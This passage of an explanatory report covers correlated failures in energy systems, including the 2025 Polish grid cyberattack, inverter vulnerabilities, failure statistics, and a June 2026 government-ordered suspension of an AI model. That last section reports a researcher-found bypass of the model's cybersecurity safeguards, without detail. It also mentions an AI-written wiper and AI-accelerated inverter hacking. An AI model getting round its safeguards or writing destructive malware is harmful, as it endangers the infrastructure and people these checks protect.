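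CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant at about seven in the morning. The plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Starting at about 7:30, its operators reset the affected controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, although the attackers were still in the network until after ten. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

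At first nobody at the plant suspected an attack. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, so the company assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other incidents. According to its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the analysis took more than three months, partly because resetting the controllers had also erased their records, and was not published until August.

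The attackers had reached the plant from a wind farm. Both sites were connected to a private mobile network that the regional grid operator uses to communicate with its sites, and a configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used such a route. It found that the same configuration was common in Poland and believes it is common elsewhere.

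Unlike the January report, this shows that an attacker can use a wind farm whose loss would matter little to get into a more important plant, if the two share a link. The heat plant could have had better firewalls than the wind farm and still have been exposed, because both businesses had reason to trust the connection between them.

Much of the coverage says that half a million people nearly lost their electricity, but that number may well have started as a count of heat customers. The large plant supplies heat to roughly half a million customers, and The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* describes the threat as one to heating. Insurance Journal's *Polish Premier Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Energy Facilties* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in January that half a million people nearly lost electricity, while adding that the attacks could not have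 caused a total blackout. The British government later repeated the number. Losing heat in a snowstorm is serious, but it is a different failure from losing electricity, and the wind and solar farms had no part in it.

### Which Russian service was responsible?

Investigators agreed early on that the attackers were Russian but not on who they worked for. ESET named Sandworm, a group that researchers commonly identify with a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Sandworm caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to a group the company calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm.

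CERT Polska instead linked the attack to a group known as Static Tundra, Berserk Bear or Dragonfly, because the hijacked servers and routers that the attackers had used largely matched infrastructure known from the group's earlier operations. According to The Star's *Poland faced a surge in cyberattacks in 2025* (2026), the FBI associates this group with Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The group had long shown an interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before.

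ESET and CERT Polska disagree because they looked at different evidence. ESET studied the file-erasing program and how the attackers distributed it. Both resembled what Sandworm had used in Ukraine, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used such programs in the European Union. CERT Polska examined the same program and considered the similarities too general to identify anyone, but it could not rule out that Sandworm had taken part. Another file-erasing program, used against the manufacturing company, did not help identify the attackers because a language model had probably written most of it and it had no distinctive features.

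ESET attributed only the erasing of data to Sandworm, and with medium confidence. It suggested that another group might have broken in and then handed over to Sandworm, as had happened in Ukraine earlier in 2025. A handover would reconcile the two findings, but CERT Polska also connects the FSB-linked infrastructure with the destructive stage, so the roles would have to be less clearly divided than ESET suggested.

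On 13 July 2026, Britain and the EU's member states sided with CERT Polska. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* attributes the attack to Centre 16. The EU's statement, *Cyber / Russia*, published by its diplomatic service, blames the same centre for sabotage in Poland and mentions combined heat and power plants. Neither statement gives new technical evidence. Vladimir Putin had dismissed European accusations of this kind as baseless the month before. ESET's later report on such hacking groups had still named Sandworm, according to *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*, a June article on the Polish site interaktywnie.com.

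The attribution to the FSB now looks better supported. CERT Polska investigated the whole campaign, whereas ESET based its judgement on the program it had caught at one company and did not see how the attackers got in. The governments presumably also have intelligence they have not published. If the FSB was responsible, a group that had seemed only to watch energy companies has turned to sabotage, so other owners of energy equipment cannot assume that an intruder who has done nothing for a year is harmless.

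### Why the electricity kept flowing

The wind and solar farms in these cases kept producing power because their equipment can operate without instructions. Explaining the Polish case, Dragos told SecurityWeek that most industrial devices continue in their last known state when they lose communication. Engineers build them this way because storms, cut cables and other ordinary faults often disconnect remote sites.

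How much an operator loses also depends on which link fails. Enercon lost its maintenance link, but grid operators kept theirs, so the farms could still reduce their output on request. In Poland, the grid operators lost their link, which could have become a problem on a very windy day.

A fleet can also lose more output the longer it runs without remote supervision. Suppose that each day one turbine in a hundred has a minor fault that a technician would normally clear with a remote reset. For 5,800 turbines, that means 58 extra site visits a day, and each faulty turbine stands still until its visit. Enercon has not published how much electricity it lost this way. The lost output was probably small compared with the fleet's 11 gigawatts, but it would have grown if the crews had fallen behind.

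A turbine that can operate locally will keep running if it loses contact with its operator, but it will still obey a stop command sent through a channel it accepts. At the smaller Polish heat plant, for example, the attackers reached the controllers that ran the process itself, and the steam turbine stopped. At the 30 farms, the attackers mostly damaged communication equipment, and that choice of target contributed as much to the continued output as the farms' design did.

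Nor could automatic operation have helped the owners of Deye's inverters, because by Deye's account the check that stopped them was itself automatic.

### Repair one site at a time

The attacks hit many sites at once, but the sites were not all repaired at once. At sPower, contact returned by itself in minutes because the firewalls were undamaged. Enercon's recovery took weeks because someone had to visit almost every farm to install a new modem or a mobile link. As in the CrowdStrike outage, recovery depended less on the number of units than on whether they could still be repaired remotely.

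Staff and backups also matter. The Polish heat plant had operators in the building who noticed the stoppage, and it had copies of the controllers' programs. A substation in a field has no operators on site. Dragos points out that small renewable sites have tight budgets and that many are too small for security rules to apply. The businesses with the most sites to repair therefore often have the fewest people to send.

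A second connection would have been the cheapest remedy in several of these cases, as long as it did not share the first one's weakness. Some of sPower's sites stayed in contact because they had two firewalls and only one had to restart at a time. A mobile link would have spared Enercon's farms most of their eight weeks without contact. But an extra link may also introduce a new common cause of failure. In Poland, many substations had a mobile connection as a backup, and the attackers used one to get from the wind farm to the heat plant.

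### Has any attack cut wind or solar power on a large scale?

None of these attacks caused a blackout by shutting down wind or solar farms. The largest by capacity cut off contact with 11 gigawatts of wind turbines, but the turbines kept running. In Poland, attackers briefly stopped a steam turbine. Sandworm caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 by attacking the centres and substations that distribute electricity. The Deye shutdown did take solar power away from owners, but the vendor caused it.

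These incidents don't show that such an attack is impossible. Several of the attackers were not trying to stop turbines or solar panels. Those in Japan were thieves, Conti wanted a ransom, and the people who attacked Viasat were targeting Ukraine. The attackers in Poland did want to cause damage and had access that might have allowed them to interrupt generation. They may have lacked the time or the knowledge of each site, or been satisfied with destroying equipment. Researchers have also found flaws, such as the one in Sungrow's cloud platform, that would have given an outsider much more direct control over output than anyone is known to have used.

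The count of zero is also more reliable for large losses than for small ones. Grid operators would have noticed an attack that suddenly removed several gigawatts, and they would have had to explain it. Small losses can be mistaken for ordinary faults. The Polish heat plant first blamed a contractor for its stopped turbine. The public learned sPower's name more than half a year after the attack, and only because journalists requested government records.

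## When many failures at once become a system failure

A power grid loses equipment every day as inverters burn out and turbines stop for repairs, and other plants produce a little more to compensate. CERT Polska estimates that the Polish grid could have coped with losing all 30 of the farms that attackers hit in December 2025. A loss becomes dangerous when it exceeds the reserves that grid operators keep ready and happens too fast for them to find more. Whether a fleet can cause such a loss depends on how close together in time its failures occur.

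### Equal averages, unequal bad days

Take a fleet of N units, each of which has a probability p of being down on any given day. The average number down is Np, whether or not the failures have anything to do with each other. The spread around that average depends on the correlation r between any two units, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is

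Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly how far a typical day lies from the average.

The formula adds contributions from single units and from pairs. Each unit contributes p(1 − p) by itself, plus r × p(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 other units it pairs with. A fleet of 10,000 units contains nearly 50 million pairs, so their combined contribution can outweigh that of the individual units even when the correlation is tiny.

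With 10,000 units and a 1% chance of failure, the results are:

| Correlation r | Average number down | Standard deviation | Chance that a unit is down, given that another one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 33 | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 995 | 100% |

Owners comparing notes with their neighbours would find a correlation of 0.01 very hard to notice. If one inverter has failed, the chance that a particular other one has failed too is 2% instead of 1%. Yet this correlation makes the standard deviation of the number of failed units ten times as large as it would be if failures were independent. At r = 1, all 10,000 units work on 99 days out of 100, and all of them are down on the remaining day.

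Adding more units does not solve the problem when failures are correlated. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of failures stays at about 1% of the fleet or more, even with ten million units. If failures were independent, the standard deviation would shrink relative to the fleet as the fleet grew, which is why insurers want many customers.

The standard deviation also doesn't show how often failures will exceed what the grid can spare. Suppose one fleet has no units down on half of all days and about 200 down on the others, perhaps because of the weather. A second fleet has about 99 units down on almost every day, but once in 27 years all 10,000 stop together. Both fleets have an average of 100 units down and a standard deviation of about 100. If the grid can spare 300 units, the first fleet will practically never cause trouble, but the second will cause a great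 deal on the day all its units stop.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use a simple model, the beta-factor model, to describe a fleet that runs steadily until everything stops. In this model, a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from common causes, which stop all the units at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from faults that affect each unit independently.

Engineers often apply the model to backup equipment. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both will fail in one emergency out of 10,000. If β is 10%, perhaps because the same technician services both pumps, each pump has a 0.1% chance of failing from a common cause and a 0.9% chance of failing by itself. Both will then fail in about one emergency out of 925 (0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108), almost eleven times as often as if they failed independently.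 A third identical pump would barely help, because the 0.1% chance of a common cause would remain.

In the fleet of 10,000 units, a β of only 1% is enough to cause a total outage about every 27 years. The other 99% of failures would be unrelated to each other. The fleet would also have about a 70% chance of going ten years without a total outage, and in that case its vendor could truthfully advertise a decade of excellent reliability.

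The model crudely assumes that a common cause stops everything, whereas the Deye shutdown stopped only some of the company's inverters. Engineers also have to estimate β from past failures. They can pool many years of records for pumps, but vendor-wide shutdowns are so rare that any β for a brand of inverter would be a guess.

### What the European grid can lose at once

Most of continental Europe shares one synchronised grid, which runs at 50 hertz when generation matches consumption. If a large power station suddenly stops, the frequency falls across the whole area within seconds. Grid operators therefore keep a reserve of plants and batteries that respond automatically.

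For a long time they sized this reserve for a "reference incident", the worst combination of outages they expected. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), a document on the website of ARERA, the Italian energy regulator, puts this incident at a loss or surplus of 3,000 megawatts. The EU's energy regulation agency explained that the rule had to cover the loss of two nuclear units, according to the *35rd SO ESC Minutes* from a meeting held by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Something very close to that happened in France in 2023, when two nuclear plants tripped simultaneously and the grid lost 2,660 megawatts, but the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz.

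That was well within the normal range. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022) treats the system as under control while the frequency stays within 0.2 hertz of 50. Outside that band, operators need emergency measures to prevent a blackout. The reserve is meant to handle a loss of up to 3,000 megawatts, but a larger loss does not necessarily cause the grid to collapse. Faults have occasionally split the continental grid into separate parts and caused a larger imbalance than the reference incident, but the whole continent did not black out.

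In December 2025 the operators replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic one, according to the version history of ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019). They now start with a reserve equal to the reference incident and simulate at least 200 years of operation, minute by minute, with random outages and other disturbances. If the reserve is insufficient more often than once in 20 simulated years, they add 100 megawatts and run the simulation again, so the reserve can be higher than 3,000 megawatts but not lower.

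The new method is an improvement because it considers disturbances that coincide. But it simulates outages only of grid elements that each cause a relevant imbalance when they fail. A single rooftop inverter would never qualify, so the calculation could easily omit a fleet of them, even if their combined output exceeded that of any power station.

### How much capacity one maker can reach

Manufacturers do not publish how much capacity they can control remotely, so DNV estimated it from shipments in its study for SolarPower Europe. Manufacturers shipped about 350 gigawatts of inverters to Europe between 2015 and 2023. Huawei shipped 114 gigawatts, nearly a third of the total. Sungrow shipped 54, SMA of Germany 30, and SolarEdge of Israel 25.

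Assuming that each maker could reach 70% of its inverters, DNV found that seven makers had remote access to more than 10 gigawatts each and 13 had access to more than 5. The shipment figures in the same study give six and 12, perhaps because they leave out inverters from before 2015.

All these figures are probably too high. Europe had about 337 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, less than the total capacity of the inverters shipped by the end of 2023, so some of those inverters must have been replacements or still in warehouses. Many large plants also cut off the maker's direct access once they are running, and solar plants produce nothing at night. But even if the estimates for the largest makers are several times too high, the true figures would still exceed 3 gigawatts on a sunny day.

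The political debate is mostly about countries, and concentration by country is even greater. China had around 80% of the world's manufacturing capacity for solar and battery inverters in 2025, according to the IEA. *Foreign Inverter Ban* (Martin, 2026) cites a government figure that companies with American headquarters supplied only 7% of inverter shipments in the United States in 2020.

Concentration in one country and concentration in one company create different risks. A faulty update normally affects only one company's inverters, so SMA's 30 gigawatts matter for the same reason as Sungrow's 54. A country is a common cause of failures only if someone there can direct several companies at once. Experts quoted in a 2025 Reuters article on Chinese inverters, republished by TechCentral, argue that the Chinese government might be able to do this because the law requires Chinese companies to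 cooperate with its intelligence agencies. There is no publicly known case of it doing so with inverters.

American import rules now reflect the difference between a local failure and a grid-wide one. In July 2026, the US communications regulator added foreign-made inverters to its list of security risks. FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes the government's reasoning, which included the possibility that foreign firms could turn the inverters off. A month later, a revised FCC notice (2026) narrowed the entry to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and can have a remote connection. The Department of War had reasoned that an inverter that cannot connect to the grid can cause only local problems. That reasoning is sound for the grid, but a local problem can still be serious for a household, as it was in Costa Rica.

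### DNV's 3-gigawatt warning

The study is best known for concluding that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts "can have significant implications for Europe's power grid". It adds that over a dozen makers, Western and non-Western, control significantly more than that. According to Energy Global's *New report*, DNV assessed 14 areas of risk and rated three critical, six high and five medium.

In DNV's simulations, the European grid was "quite resilient" to sudden losses of generation, and DNV cites the French case as confirmation. The simulations therefore do not support the idea that switching off 3 gigawatts of solar power would black out Europe. The worrying scenarios involved manipulation that disturbed the grid's voltage. Abrupt voltage changes can make protective equipment disconnect other power plants, and each disconnection can set off more. DNV could not tell how far the existing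 voltage controls would contain this, and a physical test at that scale is not feasible.

The study's public version reasonably leaves out the detailed scenarios and results because they are sensitive, so outsiders cannot check the 3-gigawatt figure or see how much it depends on the time of day and the region. The warning is more credible because it comes from a solar trade association, which has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of solar power. However, the association's proposed limits on remote access from outside the EU would benefit European manufacturers.

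If DNV is right, a fleet that keeps running with bad settings sent through a control channel could do more damage than a mass shutdown.

### Flaws that nobody is known to have used

Security researchers regularly find weaknesses that could have affected a large part of a fleet. In March 2025, the security company Forescout (2025) announced 46 new ones in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some would have let an outsider take control of inverters. All three makers fixed the reported problems.

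BetaNews' *Here comes the sun -- along with the solar power vulnerabilities* reports that Forescout examined six makers and found no new flaws at Huawei, Ginlong Solis or GoodWe. This does not show that their products are safer, since one team can easily miss what another would find. Forescout sells protection against such attacks, and its announcement warns of hospitals losing access to critical equipment, which goes well beyond what the flaws demonstrate. But the makers whose products had the new flaws, one of them German, did consider them real enough to fix.

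In March 2026 the security firm Jakkaru, which later found the flaw in Sungrow's cloud platform, disclosed a weakness in a small inverter from the Chinese company APsystems. An outsider could have used this weakness to shut down many of the inverters at once. pv magazine reports that Jakkaru found about 100,000 vulnerable devices online, out of roughly 600,000 APsystems installations worldwide, and suspected that other products might also be affected. APsystems told the magazine that it had completely updated the security of the connection between its devices and its servers, and that all its products now met European cybersecurity standards.

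Companies such as Anker sell the same inverter under their own names, so a buyer who chooses two brands to diversify could end up with two copies of one device. Counting brands underestimates how likely units are to fail together whenever they share hardware or a cloud service.

The APsystems repair was also slow. Jakkaru reported the flaw in November 2025, and the company expected to need about three months because it had to change its servers as well as its devices. Sungrow, by contrast, fixed its platform within a day. During a long repair, the whole fleet's safety depends on nobody else discovering the flaw, and discovery is getting faster. Marlon Starkloff, Jakkaru's managing director, estimated that compromising the inverters would have taken about three days without AI but took one hour with it.

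American products have had similar problems. In August 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *EG4 Electronics EG4 Inverters (Update A)*, an advisory on weaknesses that could have given an attacker control of seven EG4 product lines. EG4 had fixed some of them on its servers and was preparing new hardware for the rest. CISA knew of no attacks that had used them. Nine months earlier, EG4 had publicly promised not to install unauthorised code to disable its customers' inverters. The company may well have kept that promise, but such a promise does not protect a fleet from an outsider who gains the vendor's access.

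In the beta-factor model, these flaws count as common causes, but as far as anyone knows, they existed for months or years without stopping a single unit. They therefore don't appear in outage statistics, and an engineer who estimated β from past outages alone would probably set it too low.

### The search for undocumented parts

A May 2025 Reuters report on undocumented communication devices raised a different worry, that equipment might contain a channel its owner does not know about. This would matter most at large solar farms, where a hidden radio could bypass the firewall meant to separate the inverters from their maker.

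Reuters' two anonymous sources did not name a manufacturer. Huawei, the largest maker, declined to comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements". The US Department of Energy said that undocumented functions might not reflect malicious intent, but that buyers needed to know about them. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security expert Schneier (2025) called Reuters' article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

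The department's laboratories later inspected about 30 Chinese-made inverters and found two whose communications differed from the documentation, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). They judged both differences unintentional. The department noted that documents often list only the communication features the maker has activated, which could explain many mismatches. A similar alarm in Denmark turned out to concern other energy equipment, not solar inverters.

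Thirty inverters is a small sample. If one inverter in a hundred contained a malicious part, a random sample of 30 would miss it about three times out of four. But inverters of the same model are nearly identical, so taking one apart can reveal much about thousands of others. The inspection makes it unlikely that hidden radios are common in the models the laboratories examined, though it cannot rule out a few modified units. The department thought undocumented communications in a single inverter were unlikely to affect the whole grid. Coordinated manipulation at many sites could have larger effects, but would be harder to carry out.

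### Germany's 50.2-hertz problem

The clearest example of a dangerous correlation in solar power comes from Germany, where until 2011 solar systems switched themselves off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economy ministry (BMWi), describes a study by the consultancy Ecofys which found that systems with a combined capacity of around 9 gigawatts could shut down abruptly on a sunny day. This risk involved no attacker, hidden part or dominant vendor.

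The rule was sensible for a single system, because a frequency above 50 hertz means there is too much power on the grid and generation should be reduced. But all the solar systems had the same threshold. If a fault somewhere in Europe pushed the frequency up to 50.2 hertz, they would all stop at almost the same moment and turn a modest surplus into a shortage of up to 9 gigawatts, three times the reference incident. The threshold was also badly placed, because 50.2 hertz is exactly where the normal range ends and the operators' fast reserves are already fully in use.

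As with Hawaii's disconnection rule, buying from a different maker would not have helped. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation* (2013) warned in general terms that applying a single frequency threshold to many units at once could endanger the whole system. The problem extended beyond solar power. The ministry's page also mentions wind farms and biomass, hydroelectric and small cogeneration plants, some of which would disconnect when the frequency fell too low.

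The four German transmission grid operators and the solar industry's association were among those who commissioned the study, according to NS Energy. A presentation of its results, FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), counted about 315,000 systems that needed new settings and exempted small rooftop systems on single-family homes. One proposed fix was to give different types of inverter different shutdown frequencies, so that each system would still switch off when there was far too much power, but not all at once. In the variance formula, this lowers r and leaves p roughly unchanged.

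The government ordered the retrofit in July 2012 through a regulation, the *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2012). pv magazine (2014) reported that about 200,000 installations had the new settings by August 2014. Work on some 90,000 medium-sized systems had missed its May deadline because so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers were involved. Enphase's remote update in Hawaii corrected a similar flaw in one day. A central control channel adds a common cause of failure, but it can also be used to remove one much faster than is possible through hundreds of thousands of separate appointments.

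Italy began its own large retrofit programme. A great many devices still share the limits for new European installations, 47.5 and 51.5 hertz. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* (2014) modelled how the disconnection settings of different countries and technologies together affected the stability of the common grid. The new limits are safer mainly because they are much further from 50 hertz, so an ordinary disturbance is unlikely to reach them.

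## An AI model withdrawn from all customers in June 2026

The provider of a hosted AI model can withdraw it even faster than Enphase updated its inverters in Hawaii. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its newest model, the three-day-old Claude Fable 5, from every customer within hours of receiving an order from the US government.

As in the Deye shutdown, customers lost a working product because of a dispute they had no part in. The public record is much better than it was for Deye, because Bloomberg published the order and one customer logged the minute when the model stopped responding.

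### The order and the cut-off

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

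At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, explains that the Commerce Department can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

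In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when his access ended. He had read Anthropic's announcement by 9:01 pm and could still use the model, so he ran a program that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm. At 9:59 pm he received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model still available. He lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter. Customers reading Anthropic's website that Friday evening had about an hour's warning, perhaps slightly more.

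### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

The order defined its targets by nationality, which hosted services do not normally record. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the definition covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. Blocking requests from abroad would therefore have missed a Canadian visiting Chicago and unnecessarily cut off an American living in Paris.

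Business customers made the problem harder because an insurer's API key, for example, identifies the company but not the employee making a request or that employee's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the restriction also covered internal tools and automated agents that call a model without anyone logging in. To apply the order selectively, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check their own staff and build the results of those checks into their software.

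Anthropic said the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, disabling both models for everyone was the safest option.

This explanation is convincing for Fable 5 but weaker for Mythos 5, since Anthropic knew its few partners by name. However, those partners also employ foreign nationals and would have had to exclude them. The eventual solution for Mythos 5 was to change the order to exempt approved organisations and their foreign employees.

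A vendor can cut off a particular group of users only if it can identify them. Anthropic could disable one account or one model but could not block users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from every customer. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that users would have to prove their citizenship in future, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Such checks would have spared American customers in June, but would also have made it easier to cut off only foreign customers.

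### Several sellers, one model

Many customers bought Fable 5 through companies other than Anthropic. GitHub (2026), which offered it in its Copilot coding assistant, suspended it the same day in every version of the product. AWS said late that Friday that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". The request is consistent with how AWS's Bedrock service works, since model makers have no direct access to their models there.

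A customer with two suppliers of Fable 5 therefore had no more protection than a customer with one, just as buying the same APsystems inverter under two brand names adds no protection. Buying a different model did help, even from the same maker. GitHub kept Opus 4.8 and its other Claude models running. Fable 5 was off by default for business customers, and those whose administrators had not switched it on noticed no change in their tools.

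### The reported bypass

The government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found it, and the government learned of their report.

Rozenshtein summarises the fullest public version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls after it refused. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concern (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

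Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that no provider can make a model completely resistant to such methods, so applying the same standard generally would stop nearly all releases of advanced models. It also objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably counts everyone who could have used Fable 5, since far fewer are likely to have tried it in three days.

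After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. It added that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Anthropic has made the stronger public case on the technical question, mostly because it published its reasons and the government published almost nothing. But those reasons rest on the company's tests of its own product and its account of what government testers thought. The claim that Anthropic refused an earlier request to fix the problem is harder to assess, because Anthropic did not address it in either statement and the public evidence for it comes from current and former officials who were defending the order.

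Most outside commentary criticized the order, including some from people who want governments to oversee AI. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of such oversight, concluded that the order had not improved safety. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the order hurt the defenders it was supposed to help. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, complained that the government had "reviewed and cleared" the model before launch. "Cleared" is too strong, because the government had helped test the safeguards under a voluntary arrangement, and Anthropic did not claim that the government had approved the release.

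In Europe, some people saw the order as proof that Washington could switch off their AI. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* reasonably rejects the idea that Europe was the target, since customers in the United States lost the models just as completely as those in France. It suggests that officials had a safety concern and used the only legal tool available. But European customers still depend on American decisions, and they can lose access even when nobody means to cut them off.

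### Can an answer be an export?

Export controls normally apply to things that leave the country, such as chips or technical designs. Fable 5's weights stayed on servers, and customers received only the model's answers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

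The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but its order applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein still considered the legal basis plausible because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the order covered the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.

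According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the responsible bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. One department could therefore remove a product worldwide without having to persuade anyone outside it.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws the general lesson that an administrative order can end access to a hosted frontier model at any time and without notice. It also doubts that Chinese open-weight models are safe insurance against American decisions, because China could change its policy too. Such a change would mainly threaten future releases, not existing copies.

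### Back in stages, with a stricter filter

The government let Mythos 5 return first, while the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic began restoring access for American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so even approved organisations could not be sure of keeping access.

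On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry waited slightly longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

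The model returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. When it flags a request, Fable 5 users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Within days, some users complained about tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. German owners of Deye's balcony inverters could try to keep out an unwanted update, but customers of a hosted model cannot because the provider runs the filter.

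Subscribers went 19 days without access to Fable 5 but lost only about ten days of included use, because Anthropic had planned from the start to remove the model from its subscription plans on 23 June and charge for it separately, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported at launch. Anthropic included the model again from 1 July, at first for up to half of a subscriber's weekly limit, and eventually extended the included access to 12 July.

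### Looking for the damage

The strongest public claim of harm comes from Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion's product depends on Anthropic's models and that its developers include Canadians working in Canada. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said the order had sidelined its engineers.

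These are allegations in a lawsuit, and a company that sues has every reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms. Legion had used Fable 5 for at most three days and could still use Opus 4.8, which it had presumably been content with the week before. Its better argument is that a young company may never catch up after falling behind its rivals, although its rivals had lost the model too.

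Axios wrote that the loss had weakened the cyber defences of American allies, but did not describe a specific attack that Mythos 5 would have prevented. Such harm would be hard to observe, because defenders do not know which flaws they have failed to find.

The best evidence on ordinary users comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) by Yining Hua of Harvard University, who treated the suspension as a natural experiment. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. She used data on pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from the public code-hosting site GitHub. Many pull requests include the name of the AI model that helped write them.

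The developers switched models almost immediately. While Fable 5 was available, 82% of their pull requests named it. During the suspension, under 1% did, and about three quarters named Opus 4.8. The developers kept working at about the same pace, opening an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension and 4.8 before Fable 5 existed. The share of pull requests that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when the developers had Fable 5, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). One alternative analysis found a significant difference of 3.6 points.

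Acceptance is a crude measure of useful work. Projects were already accepting over 90% of these developers' pull requests before Fable 5 appeared, so a better model had little room to raise the figure. In a sample Hua examined more closely, the developers themselves had approved 95% of the changes. Her results don't rule out that the work took more effort or was of lower quality without Fable 5, but they make it unlikely that losing the model stopped many of these developers from working. Only 27% of their pull requests named the model after it came back, though the stricter filter and new usage limits may partly explain that.

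These developers had an unusually good fallback in Opus 4.8. It scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark, but it came from the same company, ran in the same tools and took a moment to select. The results would probably have been very different if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models.

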